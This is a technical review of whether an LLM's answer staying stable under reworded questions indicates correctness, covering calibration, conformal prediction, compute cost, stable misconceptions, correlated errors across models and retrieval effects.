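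The link was weakest on adversarial questions, probably because people wrote them by trying out questions on a model until it failed. This tends to collect errors that the model makes with high confidence, which a small change of wording won't overturn. BLIP's confidence fits this explanation. Among the most confident tenth of its answers, it was right 99.9% of the time on VQAv2 and 91% on OK-VQA, but only 69% on AdVQA. The right answers on AdVQA were also fragile. Answers spread almost evenly over the six levels of agreement, so only about one in six was fully stable. Stable errors and fragile right answers together bring s_R and s_W close to each other.

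### Reading the score as a probability

Setting a threshold requires only a score that ranks right answers above wrong ones. Some users also need the score to be a reliable probability, for example to tell a client that an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, distinguish ranking, which AUROC measures, from calibration. A score is calibrated if a fraction q of the answers that score q are right. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, a model that gives every answer a score of 80% and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't rank right answers above wrong ones.

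The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester groups answers by score, finds the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. In the invented example, the 500 fully stable answers have a score of 100% and an accuracy of 95%, a gap of 5 points. The 70 answers that no rewording supported have a score of zero, but 36% of them are right. Over all six groups, the ECE is 11.4%. The tester could remove most of this error by replacing each score with the accuracy measured at that level, but measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers.

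Without an answer key, the argument for reading stability as a probability rests on the earlier account of random shifts, in which more rewordings keep an answer when the model prefers it more strongly. The size of the shifts did not affect ranking, but it strongly affects calibration. Shifts with a scale of 3 turned a probability of 99% into a score of 82%. That score is accurate if the model is overconfident and gets only 82% of such questions right, but far too low if the model is right 99% of the time.

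In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang and colleagues call this effect tempering. For a scale s, they approximate the share of rewordings that keep the answer as

0.5 + (p − 0.5)/s

where p is the probability the model assigns to it. This is accurate only for p near one half (it gives 66% instead of 82% in the example above), but it shows the direction. If the model also samples its answers with randomness, that noise adds to the noise from rewording, and the combined scale is the square root of the sum of the two squared scales.

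Rewording should therefore improve calibration in overconfident models if the shifts are about the right size, but the method doesn't ensure that they are. Yang and colleagues looked for a balance between accuracy and calibration by adjusting how varied the rewordings were for each model, which a user couldn't do without an answer key.

Their results on ARC-Challenge, the school science questions, show a clear improvement. The figures are ECE, so lower is better. The first column shows the error when every answer is treated as certain, and the last shows it under the rewording rule with the best Brier score for that model.

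| Model | Trust every answer | Temperature sampling | Model's own probabilities | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.8% | 27.2% | 25.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.7% | 21.1% | 36.2% | 11.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.2% | 12.2% | 13.2% | 8.4% |

Across three models and three question sets, confidence scores from rewording had a lower ECE than the model's own probabilities in eight of nine cases. The simple version of the theory, with a scale of 1, predicts that rewording should only recover those probabilities, not improve on them. Larger shifts acting on overconfident models would explain the improvement.

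As with AUROC, the improvement came with lower accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the majority answer was less accurate than the original by 14 points for Mistral, 11 for Llama-2-7B and about six for Llama-2-13B. The model's own probabilities had better Brier scores in seven of the nine cases. More rewordings lowered the ECE further but also lowered accuracy slightly, and the Brier score was best with about five.

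### Rewording mixed with other noise

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original answer and scores it by how similar the answers to altered prompts are. The paper illustrates the method with the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" GPT-3 answered no and assigned that answer a likelihood of 92%. The answer is wrong, because Jay-Z is more than a decade older. GPT-3 answered yes to two of four paraphrases and no to the others, and SPUQ lowered the confidence to 50%.

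For longer answers, where exact matches are rare, the score is a weighted average:

c = Σ wᵢ · s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here, s measures the similarity between the original answer y₀ and the answer yᵢ to an altered prompt. The weight wᵢ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so paraphrases that differ more from the original count for less.

Gao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, on four sets of questions. SPUQ cut the ECE by 50% on average compared with the other methods, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and the questions. On a summarization task, ChatGPT's ECE was 20.9% with SPUQ and 40.6% with ordinary resampling. The benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts.

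Rewording accounts for only part of that gain. SPUQ could also raise the temperature, add meaningless characters such as extra question marks, or change the general instructions a chat model receives before the question. The researchers used 30 questions with known answers to pick the best combination for each model and question set. Raising the temperature by itself tended to improve calibration, and the resampling method that SPUQ beat kept the original temperature.

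One set of results for GPT-4 comes close to separating the two effects. With the temperature raised by 1.3, paraphrasing gave an ECE of 10.2% and meaningless characters gave 10.3%. With a rise of only 0.3, paraphrasing gave 8.2%. Paraphrasing was the best of the three ways of changing the prompt in more than half of the tests, so it probably contributes. But these results don't support crediting it with the whole 50%.

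Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods, including SPUQ, on four newer models, among them GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. No method was best in every setting. The methods that did well in most settings combined several signals, such as the model's stated confidence and the agreement between its answers, or had the model compare candidate answers.

### When the model's probabilities are visible

If stability estimates a hidden probability, a tester who can see that probability may not need the rewordings. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, answered 861 yes-or-no questions about whether an image showed a particular finding, along with about five rewordings of each.

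At least one rewording changed the model's answer on 74% of the questions, yet the model got 78.7% of the original questions right. These two numbers limit how well a strict stability check could work. Even if all the stable answers (26%) were right, about 53% of all answers would be right but unstable. If a check flagged every answer that changed, at most 29% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 21% if it flagged answers at random.

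The strict rule is part of the cause. If all questions were equally fragile and each rewording had a 24% chance of changing the answer, 74% of questions would have at least one change. Counting agreements, as Khan and Fu do, would separate an answer that changed once from one that changed every time.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then trained a small add-on to the model on 2,000 questions, rewarding both accuracy and consistency. Accuracy rose to 91.4%, and the share of answers that changed when the question was reworded fell to 13%. To screen the remaining errors, they used the entropy of a single answer, which is highest when the model gives each option a 50% probability. In a yes-or-no question, entropy depends only on the margin between the two options. A small margin makes the answer more likely to be wrong and more likely to change with a rewording, so entropy can be used to predict both.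 Its AUROC was 82.3% for predicting which answers would change and 86.2% for predicting which were wrong.

When the adapted model declined the fifth of the questions with the highest entropy (80% coverage), its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3%, and the share of answers that changed with the wording fell by about half. About 69% of the model's errors were on the declined questions (flag recall), and about 30% of its answers to those questions were wrong (flag precision). At a permitted risk of 5%, it could answer 88.5% of the questions. Choosing which questions to decline didn't require any rewordings. Rescaling the model's confidence by one number, fitted on questions with known answers, reduced the ECE from 11.1% to 3.6%.

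The same entropy screen worked about as well on a second medical model, LLaVA-RAD, after training. All of the questions were about one kind of image and had yes-or-no answers, which a single margin determines. The experiments didn't include free-text answers, which have no single margin. Still, the results agree with the BLIP figures on OK-VQA. When the probabilities are available, checking them takes less computation than rewording the question and seems to work at least as well.

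### Returning a set of answers

Declining to answer gives the user nothing, even when the model has narrowed the choice to two options. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that instead returns a set of options, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with rewording for multiple-choice questions.

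The basic method starts with questions whose answers are known, say 999 of them. For each question, the tester scores the right option as 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that option. To include the right option 90% of the time, the tester sets the cutoff at the 900th smallest of these scores. For a new question, the method returns the set of options whose scores are no higher than the cutoff. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 999, the score of its right option is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff.

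This works with any score, but a poor score produces large sets, and a set that contains all six options is useless even though it always includes the right answer. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the rate may be lower than 90% for a particular kind of question. Statisticians call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", but we call it the inclusion rate to avoid confusion with the share of questions answered.

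The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping the new question with any of the old ones would not change the statistics. Rewording can break this if the tester sets the cutoff with the original questions and users phrase theirs differently, because the scores may shift. Xin and colleagues try to prevent this by writing six rewordings of every question, both when setting the cutoff and when using it, and averaging each option's score over all six.

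The proof that the guarantee still holds also assumes that rewording a reworded question produces the same range of wordings, with the same probabilities, as rewording the original. The averages for a user's version and for the original would then follow the same distribution. If the two distributions of rewordings differ by up to ε on average (measured by total variation, the largest gap in the probability they give to any event), the inclusion rate can be off by as much as m·ε for m rewordings. With six rewordings and a difference of 1%, the error could be as large as six percentage points.

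There is no reason to expect a real rewriting system to meet this condition exactly, and Xin and colleagues don't claim that theirs does. They tested the method with a target inclusion rate of 90%, keeping the cutoff from the original questions and rewording only the new ones. The inclusion rate was 85.5% on MMLU (a set of general-knowledge questions), 87.6% on a dialogue task, 89.1% and 89.5% on two other tasks, and 93.1% on a summarization task. The method roughly held up, but its rate on MMLU was too low for a user who needed a firm 90%.

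The sets were much smaller than with the model's raw probabilities, but rewording contributed little to the reduction. Most of it came from a proxy, a small network that estimates the probability of each option from the model's internal state. The researchers measured this by adding one component at a time, using Qwen3-8B and averaging over five question sets.

| Method | Average set size | Inclusion rate | Options that change |
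|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities, one wording | 2.89 | 91.4% | 0.36 |
| Proxy trained on original questions | 1.37 | 89.6% | 0.20 |
| Proxy also trained on rewordings | 1.36 | 90.0% | 0.20 |
| The same, averaged over six rewordings | 1.33 | 89.8% | 0.17 |
| Raw probabilities averaged over six rewordings | 2.04 | 86.1% | 0.58 |

The last column counts how many options enter or leave the set when someone rewords the question. The proxy reduces the set size from 2.89 to 1.37, which is about 97% of the total reduction to 1.33. Averaging over rewordings made the sets about 16% more stable with the proxy, but without the proxy it made them less stable and pushed the inclusion rate well below the target.

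Training the proxy took access to the model's internal state and up to 4,000 questions with known answers for each set. Paraphrase stability is attractive when a user has neither. The proxy was also far more accurate than the model's raw probabilities, choosing the right option 94.4% of the time on the summarization task compared with 59.7%. The model evidently contained the information already, and a small trained network extracted it much better than averaging over rewordings did.

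### What the delay costs

Xin and colleagues also timed the full method with six rewordings. It took between 22.7 and 83.4 times as long as getting probabilities from a single wording. When MMLU questions were processed one at a time, the full method took 1.6 seconds per question, compared with 0.02 seconds for a single wording. Processing 16 questions at once reduced these times to 0.36 and 0.01 seconds per question.

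Writing the rewordings took 67% to 97% of the time. For single questions, using two rewordings instead of six saved less than 4%, so asking for fewer barely shortens the delay. Storing the rewordings and the model's internal states in advance reduced the remaining work to 0.2 milliseconds or less, but this works only for questions the system has seen before.

These ratios are high partly because the baseline takes so little computation. Reading the probabilities of six options takes a single pass through the model, whereas writing a sentence takes one pass for every word fragment. If a model reasons at length before it answers, writing six short questions adds little computation, and the total is closer to seven times that of answering once. The user still pays for all the extra answers, but Gao and colleagues point out that they can be generated in parallel, which keeps the wait short.

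## The view that stability shows consistency and not truth

Ganesh and colleagues gave Llama 3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, a medical exam question about a pregnant woman with symptoms of Lyme disease. The model chose the antibiotic tetracycline, and it kept choosing it when they reordered the options. Tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy that amoxicillin does not have. A check that scores answers by their stability would have given this answer its highest score.

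On this view, the check can work correctly even when the answer is wrong, because it measures only consistency. Rewording the question doesn't change the model, so if something in the model's training produces the same error for every wording, no set of rewordings will expose it. Ganesh and colleagues add that unstable errors confuse users and erode their trust, while stable errors spread misinformation because everyone who asks gets the same false answer.

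### The cap on flag recall

If a model repeats a particular wrong answer with probability q each time someone rewords the question, and the rewordings act independently, then it repeats that answer for all m rewordings with probability q^m. As m grows, this probability shrinks toward zero if q is below 1, but stays at 1 if q is 1. So if f is the share of wrong answers with q = 1, flag recall (the share of wrong answers flagged as unstable) can't exceed 1 − f, however many rewordings the tester uses.

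Suppose a model gives 200 wrong answers and would repeat 60 of them under any rewording. For each of the other 140, the chance q that the model repeats the answer under a given rewording is 0.7. A check that flags any disagreement would flag 21% of the wrong answers with one rewording, 58% with five and 68% with ten. It can never flag more than 70%, because 60 of the 200 answers never change. Each extra rewording also gives the right answers another chance to change, so false alarms keep rising after the share of wrong answers flagged has nearly stopped rising.

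A stricter threshold doesn't help catch stable errors, because they have full agreement, the same score as the most stable right answers. A threshold strict enough to flag them would flag every answer. Stable errors also limit the AUROC. If f is the share of wrong answers that are fully stable and g is the share of right answers that are, the AUROC is at most (1 − f) + f·g/2, since a stable error ties with the stable right answers and scores higher than the rest. With f = 0.3 and g = 0.9, the AUROC can't exceed 83.5%, even if the check ranks all the other wrong answers perfectly.

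*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a related result for groups of AI agents that make yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that the agents share an internal representation of each case and that their outputs depend on the truth only through that representation. The outputs would then look the same whether the representation was accurate or systematically misleading, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. One model answering several rewordings of a question seems to fit these assumptions at least as well as several agents do. Measuring s_R and s_W therefore requires questions with known answers.

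Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, looked for a similar limit experimentally, using repeated answers to one wording. They scored how strongly each pair of answers agreed, then used questions with known answers to train a neural network to predict errors from those scores. The best existing formulas came close to the network's AUROC, which suggests that better ways of scoring the same answers would improve error prediction only slightly. Rewording the question could raise this limit somewhat by producing new disagreements.

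People can accept the cap and still find the check worthwhile. In the earlier hypothetical with 1,000 questions, 40% of the errors were stable, yet the check cut the risk from 20% to 10%. How strong the objection is therefore depends on what share of errors are stable in practice.

### How many errors are stable

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 open models from six families on eight sets of multiple-choice or true-false questions. They asked each question using 10, 20 or 50 versions of the prompt. At their threshold of 0.8, a question counts as stable if a model gives the same answer to at least 9 of 10, 18 of 20 or 45 of 50 versions.

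They then sort the answers into three groups: stable and right, stable and wrong, and dependent on the prompt. The last group includes some answers that are right under the standard prompt, because a slightly different prompt might have produced a wrong one.

The clearest contrast is between TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular myths and misconceptions, and Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions. For each of four models, the table shows accuracy averaged over the prompt versions and the share of questions on which at least one version changed the answer.

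| Model | TruthfulQA: right | TruthfulQA: changed | Med-HALT: right | Med-HALT: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| Bloom-7.1B | 23.2% | 18.4% | 28.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31.1% | 19.3% | 33.6% | 70.1% |
| OPT-30B | 22.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 50.0% |

On TruthfulQA, OPT-30B gave the same answer under all 50 versions of the prompt for 76.6% of the questions, but it was right 22.6% of the time. It therefore gave the same wrong answer every time on at least 54% of the questions, which is at least about 70% of its errors. Across all 16 models, this minimum share ranges from 67% to 82%. Flagging answers that change between these versions would catch at most a third of a model's errors, and less than a fifth for some models.

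On Med-HALT, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the same answer every time on only 30% of the questions. Even if all of those answers were wrong, they would account for at most 45% of its errors. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that models are largely guessing on Med-HALT. Many of the unstable answers are numbers, such as how long the cervix must stop dilating before doctors diagnose arrested labour. A stability check would catch many errors on this dataset, but it would also reject many right answers. The researchers reported that 15% to 20% of answers on these datasets were both right and stable, with accuracies around 25% to 30%.

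Some of this contrast may come from how the researchers varied the prompts. On TruthfulQA, they kept the question the same and reordered the six example questions and answers before it. On Med-HALT, they reordered the answer options, which also exposes a model's bias toward certain positions. Neither change reworded the question. Of the paper's three main datasets, only Wiki-FACTOR, where the model picks the true continuation of a passage, had machine-written paraphrases. Answers changed on 37% to 48% of its questions, but the researchers didn't check whether the paraphrases kept their meaning.

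One TruthfulQA error shows why the distinction matters. When asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, Llama 3-8B-Instruct consistently answered that the mouse would ask for a glass of milk, which is the plot of a well-known picture book. Reordering the examples did not change the wording of the question, so the book's phrase was there every time. A paraphrase such as "Why shouldn't mice eat biscuits?" might well have produced a different answer, so the true share of stable errors on TruthfulQA could be lower than these figures suggest.

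*On Robustness and Reliability* is closer to an ordinary paraphrase check.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used real paraphrases of multiple-choice questions. On average, models gave the same answer to every version of a question for 70% to 85% of the questions, and several of the most consistent models had low accuracy. Ganesh and colleagues found an extreme case in FEVER, a set of claims to judge true or false. Bloom-7.1B changed its answer on only 0.6% of the claims but judged just 50.0% of all the claims correctly, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

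All 16 models in the Ganesh study are small and old by current standards. The multiple-choice format also makes errors easier to repeat, because a model has only a few wrong options to choose from.

### What error detectors measure

If a model's outputs show whether it is consistent but not whether it is correct, other scores computed from them should have the same weakness. Ganesh and colleagues tested four scores that use only the standard prompt. The first two are the entropy over the answer options and perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the text of its chosen answer. The third, surprisal, compares the model's internal representation of the question with and without the answer. The fourth, adapted from SelfCheckGPT, is the probability that the model replies "Yes" when asked whether its answer is correct.

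For each of 16 models, the researchers averaged a score over the right answers and again over the wrong ones. They then used a Wilcoxon test to check whether the differences went in the same direction across the models more than chance would explain. They repeated the test with stable and unstable answers. Four scores and three question sets made 12 tests of each kind. At the 5% level, stable and unstable answers differed significantly in 11 of the 12 tests, but right and wrong answers did so in only 6. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

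The result is in the direction the view predicts, but it is weak evidence about individual answers. A score could predict correctness well within each model and still fail this test if high scores indicated correct answers in some models and incorrect ones in others. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide some predictive power. In a repeat with a stability threshold of 0.7, the counts were 12 and 4. The second count shouldn't have changed, because the threshold doesn't affect which answers are right, so something else must have differed between the runs.

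### Confident errors

A second score, such as the model's confidence, might separate stable errors from stable right answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested this on errors that persist under resampling. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all had the same meaning. They then measured how well several detectors distinguished right answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of factual questions.

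| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of resampled answers | 36–54% | 82–92% |
| Probability of the answer | 46–63% | 65–86% |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 53–75% | 67–85% |
| Trained probe | 69–79% | 86–92% |
| Trained probe plus a second model | 79–88% | 89–95% |

The first row is nearly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their perfect agreement, and the right answers can hardly agree more. The second row is more informative. It shows that the model's confidence is a poor way to tell the right answers from these errors. The probe, a small network like the proxy that Xin and colleagues trained, does better, but it too needs the model's internal state and questions with known answers.

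These errors persisted when the model was resampled, but rewording the question would probably have changed some of them, as it did with 3691. A smaller share of errors should therefore persist through rewording than through resampling.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied confident errors that a model makes even though it can give the right answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, put a short passage in front of each, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. In 10% to 40% of these cases, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

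The confident errors also recurred. When Mistral-7B answered trivia questions from TriviaQA, the overlap between its confident errors under the child's passage and those under a passage about two students was 28%, against 5% for randomly chosen errors. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) later found in *HACK* that 9% to 43% of errors made despite knowledge were confident.

Both studies show that high confidence doesn't guarantee a right answer, but the errors they report are not strictly stable, since the model answered correctly when asked without the misleading passage. A paraphrase check that rewrites the whole prompt might remove that passage and expose the error, while one that rewords only the final question would leave the passage in place.

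### Which errors survive rewording

Common misconceptions are the most familiar kind of stable wrong answer. Ganesh and colleagues report that Llama 3-8B-Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. The popular version is much more common online, and any accurate rewording of the question is still about the same events.

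Patterns repeated in the training data can produce stable errors even when none of the text is false. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on biographies of invented people, in which the surname decided attributes such as birthplace with probability ρ. When ρ was high, the models tended to give unfamiliar people the attribute that went with their surname, including people who didn't fit the pattern. Detectors that worked well at ρ = 0 did much worse at ρ = 0.9.

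Wang and colleagues found a similar error on SimpleQA. Asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model wrongly named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On Wikipedia, the phrase "computer scientist" overlaps with the wrong society about eight times as much as with the right one. The researchers also repeated questions without rewording them. In these tests, which included GPT-5, the answers agreed more often when the things named in the question and answer appeared together in many articles. A paraphrase that left out Adve's profession might have removed the link to the wrong society, but most paraphrases would keep the profession.

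Outdated facts come from text that was once correct. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which named Tuchel as the coach of the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that models without fine-tuning completed prompts about 18 recurring events with a real but older answer 81% of the time and the current one 4% of the time. No wording can bring out a fact that the training data didn't contain. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) shows that models may still give the older fact by default when the data did contain the newer one, and in those cases a different wording has some chance of correcting the answer.

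A false assumption in the question poses a different problem, because a faithful rewording has to keep it. SAC3 filters out rewordings that change the question's meaning, so it would remove any that drop the false assumption. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) includes a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, though GPT-4 came out in 2023. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) has 350 questions with false assumptions about quantum computing, such as the claim that Shor's algorithm solves the whole class of hard problems called NP-complete. GPT-5.2 Pro handled 64.9% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7%.

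The answers can still vary when the model makes up details. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested an on-device model with 110 questions that contained a false assumption, for example about something that doesn't exist. The model confidently answered 69.1% of them. If it invents a different detail for each wording, a paraphrase check will flag the answer even though the model accepts the false assumption every time.

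Models can also confuse similar things. One Med-HALT question describes a girl with missing forearm bones, underdeveloped thumbs and low counts of every type of blood cell, which point to Fanconi anaemia. Llama 3-8B-Instruct consistently chose the mechanism of Gaucher disease, a more common disorder with some of the same general symptoms. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model matched the general symptoms and overlooked the specific ones, though they didn't test this. Rewording the question would keep both sets of symptoms, so the confusion might remain.

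The last kind comes from a faulty step in reasoning. For example, if someone drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h, the average speed for the whole trip is 40 km/h, but a model that simply averages the two speeds will answer 45. The same shortcut is just as tempting if the driver becomes a cyclist or the sentences are reordered. Liu (2026) found in *LLMs as a Jury* that four models from different companies all gave the same wrong answer to 4.0% of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad mathematics questions. Wrong answers to such problems rarely match by accident, so a shared mistake in reasoning is a likely cause, although some cases could be errors in the answer key.

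Asking a model to challenge its consensus doesn't always remove these errors. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that challenges claims that repeated attempts at a long task agree on. With Claude Opus 4.8, some claims that were wrong in every attempt survived because the challenger upheld them.

### Whether a second model catches the rest

Supporters of consistency checks propose catching stable errors by adding a second model with different training, as SAC3 can do. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors made by Qwen2.5-14B. Adding a second model also raised their probe's AUROC on such errors in every test. Xue and colleagues found that a second model raised the ceiling for agreement scores, even when it was weaker than the model under test.

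Other studies find much more overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

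The 9.6% and the 60% differ partly because they are shares of different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's errors, including those that the other model answered correctly. If the second model is wrong on 40% of the first model's errors and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 24% of the errors and contradicts 76%. Free-text answers reduce the overlap further because there are more ways to be wrong. A more accurate second model is wrong less often, but when it is wrong, it is more likely to make the same mistake as the first.

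Liu offers a formula for the errors that remain. It uses the models' average accuracy a, the correlation ρ between their errors, and s, the chance that a model that is wrong gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. (This ρ is different from the one that Wang and colleagues use.) With M models and k = 1/ρ − 1, the chance that all of them give the same wrong answer is

s^M × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1

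The product is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all give the same wrong answer. Four models with an accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of 0.3 agree on a wrong answer to 0.4% of the questions if s is 0.5, and to 4.3% if s is 0.9. The formula can also describe one model answering several rewordings of a question. If its errors don't depend on the wording, ρ and s are both 1 and the result is 1 − a, the model's whole error rate.

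Liu's four models all agreed on a wrong answer to 0.4% of the competition problems in MATH-500 and to 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test with ten options per question. Only 45.8% of the consensus answers on MMLU-Pro were right, which is surprisingly low, so the test set-up may have inflated the 14.3% figure.

Shared errors can be rare and still make up a large share of the errors that remain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the consensus was right 97.3% of the time. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 1.4% of the problems, about half of the remaining errors. Some of these shared errors may again be mistakes in the answer key.

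*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A second model could therefore flag many of these errors by disagreeing, but counting votes doesn't show which model is right. On subjects where models share the same misconceptions, their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than the number of models would suggest.

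### Whether outside evidence catches the rest

Looking up the answer avoids the central problem because a document can contain information that no model learned. Ganesh and colleagues tested this by searching Wikipedia for each question and adding the results to the prompt. More answers became stable and right, but many stable errors became unstable instead, because different wordings of the question retrieved different documents. On Wiki-FACTOR, the retrieved document changed with the wording for about 70% of the questions with unstable answers, compared with about 27% of those with stable right answers.

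In one example, a model consistently gave 1992 as the year a bar owner named Tarracino retired. With retrieval, the search returned a document with the correct year, 1989, for some paraphrases, and the model corrected its answer. For the others it didn't, and the model repeated 1992. The model's consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. This helps someone using a paraphrase check, because the check now flags an error it would have missed. But retrieval also made some right answers unstable when the search returned unrelated documents for some wordings.

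The evidence also has to be correct and current. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) tested models on yes-or-no questions with and without the accompanying passages. Some passages were out of date, and adding them often made models return to old answers even when they had learned newer ones. If every rewording of a question retrieves the same outdated page, the wrong answer will again be stable, and it will also have a supporting source.

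## The view that an unstable answer often hides knowledge the model has

Systems usually withhold an answer that a paraphrase check flags, even though the model may give the right answer when the question is reworded. In the 3691 example, the model wrongly answered that the number was not prime but answered all three rewordings correctly. Withholding the wrong answer would have protected the user from the error, but using the answer to the rewordings would have corrected it.

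On this view, instability is mainly a failure of retrieval. If one wording of a question produces the right answer, the model must have the information, and the other wordings failed to retrieve it. It then makes more sense to combine the answers than to discard them. But a model can guess the right answer without having learned it. Even when it has learned the answer, a user without an answer key still has to pick it out from the wrong ones.

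### How often some wording works

Faghih and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They tested 13 models, with randomness turned off, on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic filters removed those that seemed to change the meaning, leaving about eight per question on GSM8K.

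The researchers compare a model's accuracy on the original wording with the share of questions it gets right under at least one rewording and the share it gets right under every wording. They take the first share as an estimate of what the model knows, and they call the difference between the two shares the reliability gap. The table shows some of their results on the factual questions, in percent.

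| Model | Question set | Original wording | At least one | All | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 19.8 | 31.0 | 7.6 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | SimpleQA | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o | TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 35.7 | 63.0 | 16.9 | 46.1 |

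GPT-4o got about 20% of the SimpleQA questions right as originally worded, but it got fewer than half of those right in every rewording. The gap is harder to measure on the maths problems because the paper gives two different figures for accuracy on all wordings, such as 70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K.

### What average accuracy hides

Rewording changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points in most cases and never by more than 7.3, but grades on individual questions varied much more. For up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across the rewordings. Up to 47% of the question sets (a question together with its rewordings) contained conflicting grades. Figures in the paper's appendix imply a rate of 65% for the same model and benchmark that produced the 47% figure, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

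The averages move so little because gains and losses cancel out. GPT-4.1 originally got about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions right. When each question took its most common grade across rewordings, about 45 of these were no longer right and about 46 others became right, so accuracy rose by 0.1 points. Each cell below gives the share of right answers lost this way, then the share of other answers that became right.

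| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.5% / 1.6% | 13.2% / 15.5% | 6.9% / 36.7% | 21.5% / 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% / 3.6% | 11.2% / 14.0% | 2.0% / 17.2% | 6.1% / 23.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.3% / 7.2% | 5.8% / 13.5% | 1.9% / 22.4% | 4.4% / 12.5% |

The large second numbers on GSM8K are shares of very few questions. GPT-4.1 got only about 58 of these problems wrong, so 22.4% is 13 problems, which is fewer than the 1.9% it lost, about 17 problems.

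Faghih and colleagues argue that changes in both directions under paraphrase are evidence against memorization as the whole explanation. A model that had only memorized the benchmark's wording should do worse when the wording changes, and rarely better. Still, average accuracy on GSM8K fell for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Memorized wording or faulty paraphrases could explain the drop.

### Changes that the grades miss

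These measures compare grades, so they miss any change from one wrong answer to another. For the maths problems, the researchers also compared the numerical answers. On MATH-500, GPT-3.5's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a problem differed in grade about 13% of the time, but in value about 35% of the time.

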